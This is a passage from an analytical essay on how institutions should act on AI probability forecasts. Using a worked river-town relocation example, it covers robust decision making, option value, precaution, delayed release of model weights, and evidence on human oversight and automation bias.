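A regularly updated forecast could also serve as a signpost. The council might agree now to start moving people if the forecast chance of a flood in the following year passes a certain level. But the forecast can change even when the river has not, because a developer may replace the model or refit its statistical correction. A probability that used to come out at 4% may then come out at 7%. The council would need to run the old and new versions side by side before letting the new one control the trigger, or also require a physical measurement, such as a tide gauge reading, that doesn't depend on the model.

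AI systems can also supply the possible futures that planners test their plans against. Each run of an AI weather ensemble is one such future, and planners can test a flood barrier against the worst of the 51 runs without believing that its true probability is one in 51. A forecast that comes with reasons, like the respiratory infection forecast with its 212 sources, also gives planners a list of ways events might develop. An inaccurate probability does little harm here, as long as planners don't discard a future because the system gave it a low probability.

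Researchers have begun to use AI in these planning methods. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses simulated experts to produce scenarios of how technology and society might develop together. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) concerns the framing stage, in which analysts build a model with the people the decision affects. Simulated experts can cheaply produce hundreds of scenarios, but if one language model plays every expert, they may all miss the same possibilities, and the scenarios could still cover a narrow range.

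Few institutions plan this way, and cheaper analysis would help more of them do so. Schlumberger and colleagues report that decision-makers have been slow to adopt the methods. They found 28 guides and other resources and 16 software tools, but little technical instruction on how to carry out a particular method, and the tools did not handle large problems well. Many of the examples came from water management. A town council would probably have to hire specialists to do what RAND did for the Inland Empire. Language models might eventually do some of the model-building.

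### Stress tests of banks

Banks already have to test their plans against severe futures. In a traditional stress test, supervisors or banks start from a scenario such as a deep recession and calculate the losses it would cause. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes a reverse stress test, in which supervisors gave 110 banks a loss and asked each one to work out what geopolitical events could cause it. The loss was a fall of at least 3 percentage points in the bank's core capital ratio, which is its highest-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets. Each bank had to pick the scenario most relevant and material to its own business, even if another was more likely.

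The banks' answers differed a good deal. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East with the Strait of Hormuz closed. Other common choices were an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the United States, and tensions around Taiwan. If a bank needed an implausibly large shock to lose that much capital, it might be very safe, or its model might be too insensitive to shocks. The supervisors noticed that many banks planned similar rescue measures, which would work less well if everyone took them at once. Towns along one river would have the same problem if they all counted on hiring the same temporary barriers.

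In a reverse test, the river town's planners would start from the loss of 400 and ask what could cause it under each plan. They would find the early flood even if nobody had thought of it as a scenario beforehand. They would also see that the barrier plan is weak because the barrier might not hold.

Unlike the town, banks repeat these tests and can build up more capital between them. Working backward still requires some judgment about what is likely to happen. The supervisors used the historical record to decide how bad a loss the banks should prepare for. They chose 3 percentage points because the median loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 points among European banking systems that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years.

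### Choosing which futures to include

Advocates of Robust Decision Making often say that one advantage of the method is that it needs no probabilities. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists this among the method's proposed strengths. Critics object that people still judge probabilities implicitly when they decide which futures to include.

The town's regret table supports them. Adding the early flood turned waiting from the best of the original plans into the worst, and it would have done so whether the chance of that flood was 5% or one in a million. If the analyst also added a flood high enough to overtop the temporary barrier within the year, the barrier plan would cost 420 in that future, a regret of 320, and relocating would again be the best plan. Someone who preferred to stay could then add a future in which a landslide destroys the new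 town while the old site remains dry, and relocating would look worst. Every plan has some future that would ruin it, so the analyst has to stop adding futures somewhere, usually by leaving out those that seem too unlikely to matter, which is a judgment of probability even if nobody writes down a number.

The Colorado River study shows how such judgments enter a real analysis. The Bureau of Reclamation calls its approach "non-probabilistic" because scientists disagree on how likely the various future flows are. It tested its plans in 400 futures, each a sequence of yearly river flows. According to the agency's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), half came from three collections used in full, based on recent flows, climate models and a continued drying trend. The agency used an algorithm to pick the other half from two larger collections, one of which reshuffled the years of a severe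 16th-century drought. At each step the algorithm chose the sequence that differed most from those already selected, so that the set would cover a wide range with few gaps.

Before drawing the last 150 sequences, though, the agency removed 996 of the 5,600 candidates for being too wet. It wanted to keep "dubious high flows" from shifting the whole set toward wetter conditions. It applied no matching filter to very dry sequences. There may be good reasons for this, since the river has been drying and a shortage would do great harm, but the agency was still judging the high flows unlikely when it called them dubious.

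The agency scores each plan by, among other things, the percentage of months in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, just above the level at which the dam can no longer generate power. Including more dry sequences in the set lowers this percentage, which readers can easily mistake for the chance that the lake will stay above that level. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports that some experts thought the set was still not dry enough, because the flow estimates left too little room for future scarcity caused by climate change. They disagreed with the agency about which futures to include, but this was hardly different from disagreeing about probabilities.

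Defenders of the method can reply that the judgment is at least public. The agency published its cutoffs, including the maximum flow allowed in a single year, so anyone can challenge them. It also reported how the plans performed over the next ten years in each of four bands of future flow, from conditions like those of the past decade to critically dry ones. Readers who think the dry bands are more likely than the agency does can give them more weight, which they can't do with a single probability from a language model.

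Openness did not produce a plan that works in every future. The Bureau of Reclamation found that in critically dry conditions even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries might not stabilize the reservoirs, and the seven states that share the Colorado River could not agree on long-term rules. In August 2026, with both main reservoirs at record lows, the government adopted a ten-year framework and a first set of operating rules for 2027 and 2028 (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). Under the framework, a projection that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet, or Lake Mead below 1,000, triggers consultations on further action. These signposts rely on forecasts, but only of the near future.

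A better reply to the critics is that the method changes which probabilities people have to judge. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks, and wanted to know whether it would save taxpayers money. RAND ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses (about twice those of September 11, 2001) and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to compensate.

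RAND started from a risk-modeling company's estimates of the chance of an attack and asked how wrong they would have to be to change the answer. The guarantee saved money across a wide range of assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed that Congress would compensate nobody. Lempert and colleagues note that almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. People still had to judge what was likely, but they had to consider two quantities instead of 17, and they knew how accurate their judgment needed to be.

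The town can treat the overtopping flood in the same way. Let $q$ be the chance that a flood overtops the barrier within the year, and keep the total chance of a flood at 30%. The barrier plan costs 20 for the barrier and the study, 100 more if a flood comes that the barrier can deal with or that arrives later, and 400 more if the barrier fails. Its average cost is

$$20 + 100(0.30 - q) + 400q = 50 + 300q,$$

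which exceeds the 100 for relocating only when $q$ is above about 17%. The AI forecast for any flood at all in that year is 5%, so it would have to be too low by a factor of more than three before the overtopping flood could tip the decision. If the council trusts the forecast that far, it can safely leave that future out of the table. If it doesn't, it should consider a higher barrier or relocate now.

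## The case for delay and for keeping options open

According to the AI forecast's figures, relocating the river town now would cost 100, while studying the river for a year and then deciding would cost 55 on average. Waiting is cheaper because the town will probably find out that it doesn't need to move. If it moves now, it can't use anything it learns afterwards.

Economists have worked out the value of such a delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop but never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both showed that when better information is coming, analysts who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible action too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

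### Quasi-option value

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now, or keep it and decide again in ten years, when biologists will know whether its ecological value is high or low. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses an example of this kind. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if its ecological value proves high and 60 if it proves low. Keeping it for now and clearing it in ten years is worth 140. Suppose also that the chance of a high value is 40% and clearing it now is worth 200.

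The government's best choice is to wait ten years, then keep the forest if its value is high and clear it if its value is low. This is worth $0.4 \times 320 + 0.6 \times 140 = 212$ on average, compared with 200 for clearing the forest now. An analyst who overlooks the option to decide later would recommend clearing it now, because keeping it permanently is worth only $0.4 \times 320 + 0.6 \times 60 = 164$ on average.

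Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general model. There are two periods. Let $B(0,\theta)$ be the benefit in the second period if the land is still wild, and $B(1,\theta)$ the benefit if it is developed, where $\theta$ stands for whatever people learn between the periods. The quasi-option value is

$$E\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),\,B(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B(0,\theta)],\,E[B(1,\theta)]\big\},$$

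where $E$ means the probability-weighted average. The left-hand term is the average benefit of choosing after learning $\theta$, and the right-hand term is that of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns $\theta$ can always ignore it and make the choice they would have made anyway. In the forest it is $212 - 164 = 48$. It exists only if the land is still wild, since nobody can use the information after clearing it.

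*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes this value as a tax that corrects the mistake of ignoring the option to wait. Subtracting 48 from the value of clearing the forest now reduces it from 200 to 152, which is less than the 164 from not clearing it yet, so the analyst correctly decides to wait. An analyst who has already included the option of waiting would count the same benefit twice by applying the tax. The tax doesn't rule out irreversible actions. If clearing the forest now were worth 220, the government should clear it, and Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible action may still be the right one.

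*Metis AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems and claims that standard expected-value optimization will systematically underweight quasi-option value because it treats a decision as a single calculation. The criticism is fair when a calculation leaves out the option to wait, but the 212 is itself a probability-weighted average. Someone who believes in acting on the stated probability can accept everything Arrow and Fisher proved, as long as they include waiting as an option.

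### Real options

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar argument for business investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck had already noted in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that most investments are largely irreversible but can be delayed. Fisher summarizes the 1994 book's basic model, in which a firm decides whether to build a factory that will make one widget a year forever.

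Suppose the factory costs 1,600 and the interest rate is 10%. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year the price will be either 300 or 100, permanently and with equal probability. If the firm builds now, it earns 200 this year and an average of 200 in every later year. Those earnings are worth 2,200 today, so the expected profit is 600. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price goes up. The factory is then worth 3,300 and the profit is 1,700. Because the firm makes nothing if the price falls, its expected profit from waiting is 850, or 773 in today's money, which is 173 more than it expects from building now.

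The firm's right to build later resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price, which is why it is called a "real option". Building the factory uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of building now.

Fisher argued that this option value is formally equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's. The OECD cites later work by Christian Traeger showing that the two are related but distinct. In the forest example, the quasi-option value of 48 is the value that learning adds to waiting. An investor would instead compare waiting with the best commitment available now, which gives $212 - 200 = 12$. The relevant figure for deciding how much to pay for a delay is 12.

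### What waiting is worth to the river town

To find the quasi-option value for the town, suppose it spent 10 and waited a year but learned nothing from its study. The flood has a 5% chance of coming that year, which would bring the total cost to 410. Otherwise, the chance of a later flood would be 25 in 95, or about 26%, just above the action threshold of 25%, so the town would move, for a total cost of 110. The expected cost is $0.05 \times 410 + 0.95 \times 110 = 125$. A study that removes all doubt lowers this to 55, so the quasi-option value is 70. Waiting for this study costs 45 less than relocating now, so it would remain the better choice as long as the study cost less than 55.

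The option of waiting also makes the decision less sensitive to errors in the forecast. Let $p$ be the total chance of a flood, and suppose that one sixth of it always falls in the coming year, as in the AI forecast. Waiting then costs $10 + 150p$ on average, which is less than relocating for any forecast below 60% and less than doing nothing for any forecast above 4%. The council would therefore wait at any forecast between 4% and 60%. Without the option to wait, a forecast of 30% was 5 points from the threshold between relocating and doing nothing.

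The timing of the flood matters much more than before. If the total stays at 30% and $e$ is the chance of a flood in the coming year, waiting costs

$$10 + 400e + 100(0.30 - e) = 40 + 300e,$$

which is more than 100 once $e$ is above 20%. A forecaster that gives only the total has left out the number that decides between waiting and moving, so the council should ask for separate probabilities for the coming year and for later.

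A real study would leave some doubt. Suppose its result is equally likely to be right whether or not a later flood is coming, and the town follows that result.

| Chance that the study is right | Average cost of waiting | Value of learning | Chance of an early flood above which relocating now is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 70 | 20% |
| 90% | 69.5 | 55.5 | 16% |
| 80% | 84 | 41 | 12% |
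| 70% | 98.5 | 26.5 | 6% |
| The study says nothing useful | 125 | 0 | Relocating now is always cheaper |

The two middle columns use the AI forecast's 5% chance of an early flood, and the last column keeps the total at 30%. Waiting is the better choice on average if the study is right more than about 69% of the time. At 70%, waiting saves the town only 1.5 on average, and a slightly higher chance of an early flood would eliminate that saving.

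Few studies have estimated how much waiting was worth in real decisions. The OECD describes a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of forests in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value justified keeping more forest. But it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries.

Corrigan and colleagues, in a survey the OECD also describes, found a much larger effect. They asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the project now instead of waiting a year to learn more. It came to more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement on average. The sample was small and nobody had to pay, so this is weak evidence about the price of an option, but it does suggest that people dislike committing early. *Experimental Evidence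 on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports strong laboratory support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position at first.

### When learning favors the less flexible step

Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that someone who expects to learn more should not always keep their options open. He compared pairs of decisions that were identical except that in one of them the decision-maker would receive better information before the next choice.

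For an all-or-nothing choice like the town's, expecting better information later is never a reason to commit now. The same is true for Epstein's planner, who can pave any amount of farmland for highways. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of farms and highways, the less they should pave at first.

Saving for the future is different, because the prospect of learning can lead people to keep either more or less flexibility. People can't save money they have already spent, so spending is irreversible. Someone who expects to learn which investments will do well has a reason to save more, since they will be able to invest the money better. But better investing also makes each dollar go further, so they could save less and still be comfortable later. If a standard measure of their risk aversion is below 1, they save more, and if it is above 1, they save less and so keep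 less flexibility. Similarly, Epstein found that a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterward, might order more or fewer machines when it expects to learn, depending partly on how easily workers can replace them.

In these exceptions, the first step both limits later choices and changes how much they are worth. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such cases are less common than Epstein's paper suggests. They show that the usual preference for flexibility can still hold in the machine example, and call the two cases where it clearly fails "somewhat special". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that this preference holds widely, but fails if people are sufficiently unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

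The simple result clearly applies to a town that must move all at once or not at all, but it may not apply to a government deciding how much groundwater to pump or how much carbon to emit, because the amount it chooses now affects the damage later.

### Precaution when delay is also irreversible

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting on uncertain evidence of serious harm. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The argument for keeping options open can support either waiting for more information or acting early, depending on which step is irreversible. It means waiting when that step is demolishing a town, but may mean cutting emissions now when the step is letting carbon dioxide build up in the atmosphere.

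Sunstein calls the second approach "act, then learn". On this view, regulators who face an uncertain and irreversible loss should pay for precautions that let them prevent it if it proves large, just as investors pay for options they may never use. But cutting emissions has irreversible costs too. The OECD says an analysis has to include both kinds of irreversibility, and that the option framework can do this. It is less confident in the framework when nobody knows the probabilities, although waiting may still help if it will reveal them.

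Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether expecting scientific progress is a reason to act early. In their model, people consume something that may prove toxic, the harm depends on their total consumption, and research later shows how toxic it is. Expecting the research gives them a reason to delay sacrifices, because they will later know which ones are necessary. It also gives them a reason to be careful now, because they will adjust their later consumption to the findings, which exposes them to more risk in the future.

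Which reason wins depends on two features of people's preferences. One is risk aversion, and the other is prudence, the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better information justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. If people's relative risk aversion $\gamma$ is the same at every level of consumption $c$, prudence is $(\gamma+1)/c$ and absolute risk aversion is $\gamma/c$, so the condition is

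$$\gamma + 1 > 2\gamma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma < 1.$$

This is the same dividing line as in Epstein's savings example. Climate economists often assume values of 1 or more, and at those values, expecting to learn more later gives no extra reason to act early. There may still be good reasons to cut emissions now, such as the expected damage.

Narain and colleagues reply that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Both claims can be true, because Gollier and colleagues asked what would justify earlier prevention for *any* improvement in information. A government that expects one particular study might have reason to act early even if the condition does not hold.

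A stronger version of the precautionary principle would forbid any action that might cause serious harm. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) accepts weak versions like the one in the Rio Declaration, but objects to the strong version because every option carries risks. The strong version would forbid the town both to move and to stay. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* answers that the risks are often far from equal. Saving energy, for example, could replace some offshore oil drilling and carries no appreciable risk of catastrophe. That is a good reply wherever such an alternative exists, and finding one may be more useful than debating the principle. For the town, the temporary barrier is such an alternative, provided that it holds.

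Without a barrier, a large enough loss during the delay can outweigh the value of what the town would learn by waiting. Suppose an early flood would catch residents unprepared and cause a loss of 1,200 instead of 400. The expected cost of waiting would then be $10 + 0.05 \times 1{,}200 + 0.25 \times 100 = 95$, almost as much as relocating now, even though the chance of an early flood is still 5%.

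### Waiting for a better AI forecast

AI forecasters are improving quickly, which gives an institution another reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a related choice, in which a firm can deploy AI now, wait while the technology improves, or run a pilot. If the firm waits, it spends nothing up front and can use a better system later, but it learns nothing about its own organization. A pilot costs something, but it lets the firm learn this without fully committing. Similarly, the town could just wait for next year's forecaster, or it could install river gauges while it waits, which would give any forecaster better evidence.

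A forecaster that is better on average may not be much better at forecasting this river. Its scores might have risen because it got better at forecasting elections or searched the news more thoroughly, and neither would settle a dispute between hydrologists. As a rough test, the table above implies that next year's forecast would have to be right about 70% of the time, both when a flood was coming and when one wasn't, to justify the delay if it replaced the study at the same cost.

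The council could also use the promise of a better forecaster as an excuse to wait every year, and each year of waiting would bring another chance of a flood. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delaying an action often reduces its benefits and sometimes means missing the best time for it. Delay can help only if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will become more worthwhile. Before it waits, the council should therefore be able to name the evidence it expects and the result that would lead it to act.

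When events move fast, even a large improvement in the forecast may come too late. An outbreak that doubles every three days will be about 25 times as large after two weeks. In a hospital, waiting for one more sepsis score usually does little harm, but a doctor who keeps waiting for the next one may miss the period when treatment would have helped.

### Releasing a model's weights

Releasing an AI model's weights, like clearing a forest, can be delayed but not undone, because the developer can't recall the copies. A developer that waits can still let people use the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. If a forecast gives a low chance of serious misuse, the developer can check that forecast against what users actually do before it releases the weights.

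The main objection is that some information may come only from releasing the weights. Outsiders might remove a model's safeguards by methods that the developer's own staff would never have tried. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and agree that it strengthens the case for going ahead with at least part of an irreversible project. In their example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the release of genetically modified organisms, which is closer to the release of model weights. If new information can come only from an irreversible commitment, the usual reason for caution may disappear.

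Fisher and Hanemann respond by asking whether getting the information requires the irreversible step, and if so, how large a step. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing the forest where they grow. Similarly, a developer can give the weights to outside testers under contract, or release a smaller version of the model first. OpenAI released smaller versions first with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while looking for evidence of misuse. Releasing the smaller versions was also irreversible, but it made less capability public.

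When a developer withholds a model, independent researchers can't examine it as thoroughly and small firms can't adapt it as freely. If another company has already released an equally capable model, waiting also protects almost nobody, because anyone can misuse that model instead. The value of waiting therefore depends on what other developers have released, and the developer has to estimate it again whenever that changes.

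### Ways to buy time

An institution can delay a decision and still fail to keep its options open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a real choice to make then. The town's plan to wait doesn't fully meet these conditions, because the town may have no land for the new site when the study ends and an early flood would cause a loss of 400.

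The temporary barrier adds 10 to the cost of waiting and reduces the loss from an early flood by 300, so it is worth buying if the chance of an early flood is above about 3.3%. The AI's forecast of 5% is enough to justify it, though not by much.

The town can reserve land and money for the new site so that it can still move later. It could pay a landowner for the right to buy the site within two years, then let the right lapse if the study finds no danger. A national government can also keep its options open when planning infrastructure. *Information Gains of the Policy Maker* (Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche, 2000) applies quasi-option value to a choice between an irreversible motorway and a flexible rail project that would let the government postpone deciding on the motorway.

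An expiry date prevents a delay from becoming permanent by default. The council could resolve now to start the relocation in twelve months unless the study finds the river safe. Residents who want to stay would have a reason to see that the study is finished on time. Without the date, they could prevent the relocation by prolonging the research.

Staged commitment sounds like a natural compromise, but it can cost more than either waiting or moving at once. Suppose the town spends 40 now to move its hospital, its school and the lowest streets. An early flood would then cost it only 200, and finishing the move later would cost 60. Including the study, the average cost is

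$$40 + 10 + 0.05 \times 200 + 0.25 \times 60 = 75,$$

compared with 55 for waiting. With the total chance of a flood still at 30%, and no barrier available, the partial move is the cheapest plan only if the chance of an early flood is between about 17.5% and 23%. Below that range the town pays too much for protection it is unlikely to need within the year, and above it the town should move everyone now.

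The Norwegian government spent about $9 million to build one such reserve, the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 to hold spare copies of seeds from collections around the world. In 2015 an agricultural research center that had lost access to its collection in Aleppo because of the Syrian war withdrew some of its seeds from the vault and began growing them again in Lebanon and Morocco. The vault's planners only had to judge that some collection would probably need its spare copies one day; they didn't have to forecast that war.

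## The case for leaving the decision to people, and how often they catch errors

A town that has kept its options open still has to decide at some point whether to move. One view is that people should always make that decision and treat the AI forecast only as advice.

One argument for leaving the decision to people is that they can be held accountable. Residents can demand reasons from a council member and vote that member out, but they can't do either to a model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, contrasts a licensed clinician, who answers personally for a diagnosis, with an algorithm, whose developers, buyers and users share the responsibility.

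People also know things that nobody gave the model. An engineer who walked along the levee last week may have seen a crack, and a nurse may know that an alarming blood pressure reading came from a loose cuff. An automatic trigger responds to a faulty forecast just as it does to a sound one, whereas an official can refuse to act on a forecast that makes no sense. If the action is irreversible, refusing usually leaves the option of acting later.

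Local knowledge and the power to refuse to act on a forecast are useful only if people can tell when the forecast is wrong. Researchers have run many experiments on how often they can.

### Rules on human control

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

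These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment now in force postponed them to 2 December 2027 for many systems and to 2028 for others. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It doesn't clearly include a flood forecast that a council uses to plan a relocation, and the Act exempts military systems.

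Governments have made looser commitments on military AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that nearly 60 countries had endorsed a 2023 political declaration by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train users of military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met Donald Trump in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

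The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings a leader would base that decision on. If an AI system reported incoming missiles and a president had only a few minutes to respond and no way to check the report, the president would still be in control in the statement's sense.

### The 1983 false alarm and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command center near Moscow, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight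 reflected from high clouds for missiles.

Petrov knew something about nuclear strategy that the satellite system did not take into account, and he had a second source of evidence. He later admitted that he had been only about half sure. He also thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack, and a safeguard that depends on who is on shift is weak.

In the 2003 Iraq war, the crews of American Patriot air defense batteries failed to catch similar errors. On 23 March a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile that homes in on radar. The crew fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the first incident found that the crew had been trained mainly to recognize generic threats and had learned little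 about identifying false alarms, and that missing communications equipment had left them without a full picture of the airspace. A panel advising the Pentagon found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

Both Petrov and the Patriot crews could overrule the machine, so a rule requiring human control would have treated the two cases alike. But Petrov had a reason to doubt the machine and some independent evidence, while the crews had little of either.

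People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Cases like these show that such errors can happen, but not how often they do.

### Following bad advice

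Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Van Zyl (2026) describes both in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. Most experiments measure errors of commission, the kind the Patriot crews made.

In the best-known study, which Sánchez summarizes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right, and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

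The gap overstates the harm, because the higher figures include whatever help the correct advice gave, and the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The AI was also fictitious and wrong far more often than real products are, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. Advice from a person might not have helped, since Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same bad advice impaired physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

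A council would receive a probability, and a wrong probability can mislead people too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Junior residents recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was sound and 45.3% of the time when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Senior residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, and their overall accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

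Each group had only ten residents, and the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. An expert who would notice an error that large could easily miss a smaller one, such as a flood forecast of 30% that should have been 22%. In the simple choice between moving and staying, that error would reverse the town's decision.

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses doesn't reliably keep its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those physicians averaged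 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was probably larger on the three faulty cases alone, since the averages include three cases with sound suggestions. The training may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

How many errors people catch also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The original table and the rules for choosing a figure were on the same screen. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules.

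Most forecast errors are of this harder kind. A council can check whether the model used data from the right river gauge, but it can't tell from a forecast of 30% that the true chance is 20%.

Some studies measure the harm more directly by counting how often advice makes people abandon a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Faulty advice overturned a correct assessment about 7% of the time, although the AI improved accuracy overall. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

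*Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms from real patients, in which clinicians accepted false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs.

### Missing what the machine did not flag

Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no wrong advice to look back on. In a small British experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. The comparison is with unaided readers, so the drop is a real loss in detection, but it may be smaller in ordinary screening because the researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors.

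A town could make the same mistake if its council hears from the flood forecaster only when the probability passes 20%. Officials may stop watching the river at other times, and then nobody will be looking when the model wrongly gives 3%.

An AI system can withhold its uncertain predictions so that people see less bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this approach reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but that clinicians missed more cases.

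People who review forecasts one at a time also can't tell whether the whole system is miscalibrated. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the original Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians couldn't have seen this because they see alerts one patient at a time. However careful clinicians are, someone still has to collect the forecasts and compare them with what happened.

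People may also lose the skills they need to work without the system. At four Polish endoscopy centers, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two three-month periods without randomization, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If the drop reflects lost skill, a hydrology office that stops making its own flood estimates will gradually get worse at judging the AI's.

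### Studies that find little automation bias

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) notes that many studies found automation bias, but others found little or no evidence of it. Results are also mixed on whether experts working in their own field are prone to it.

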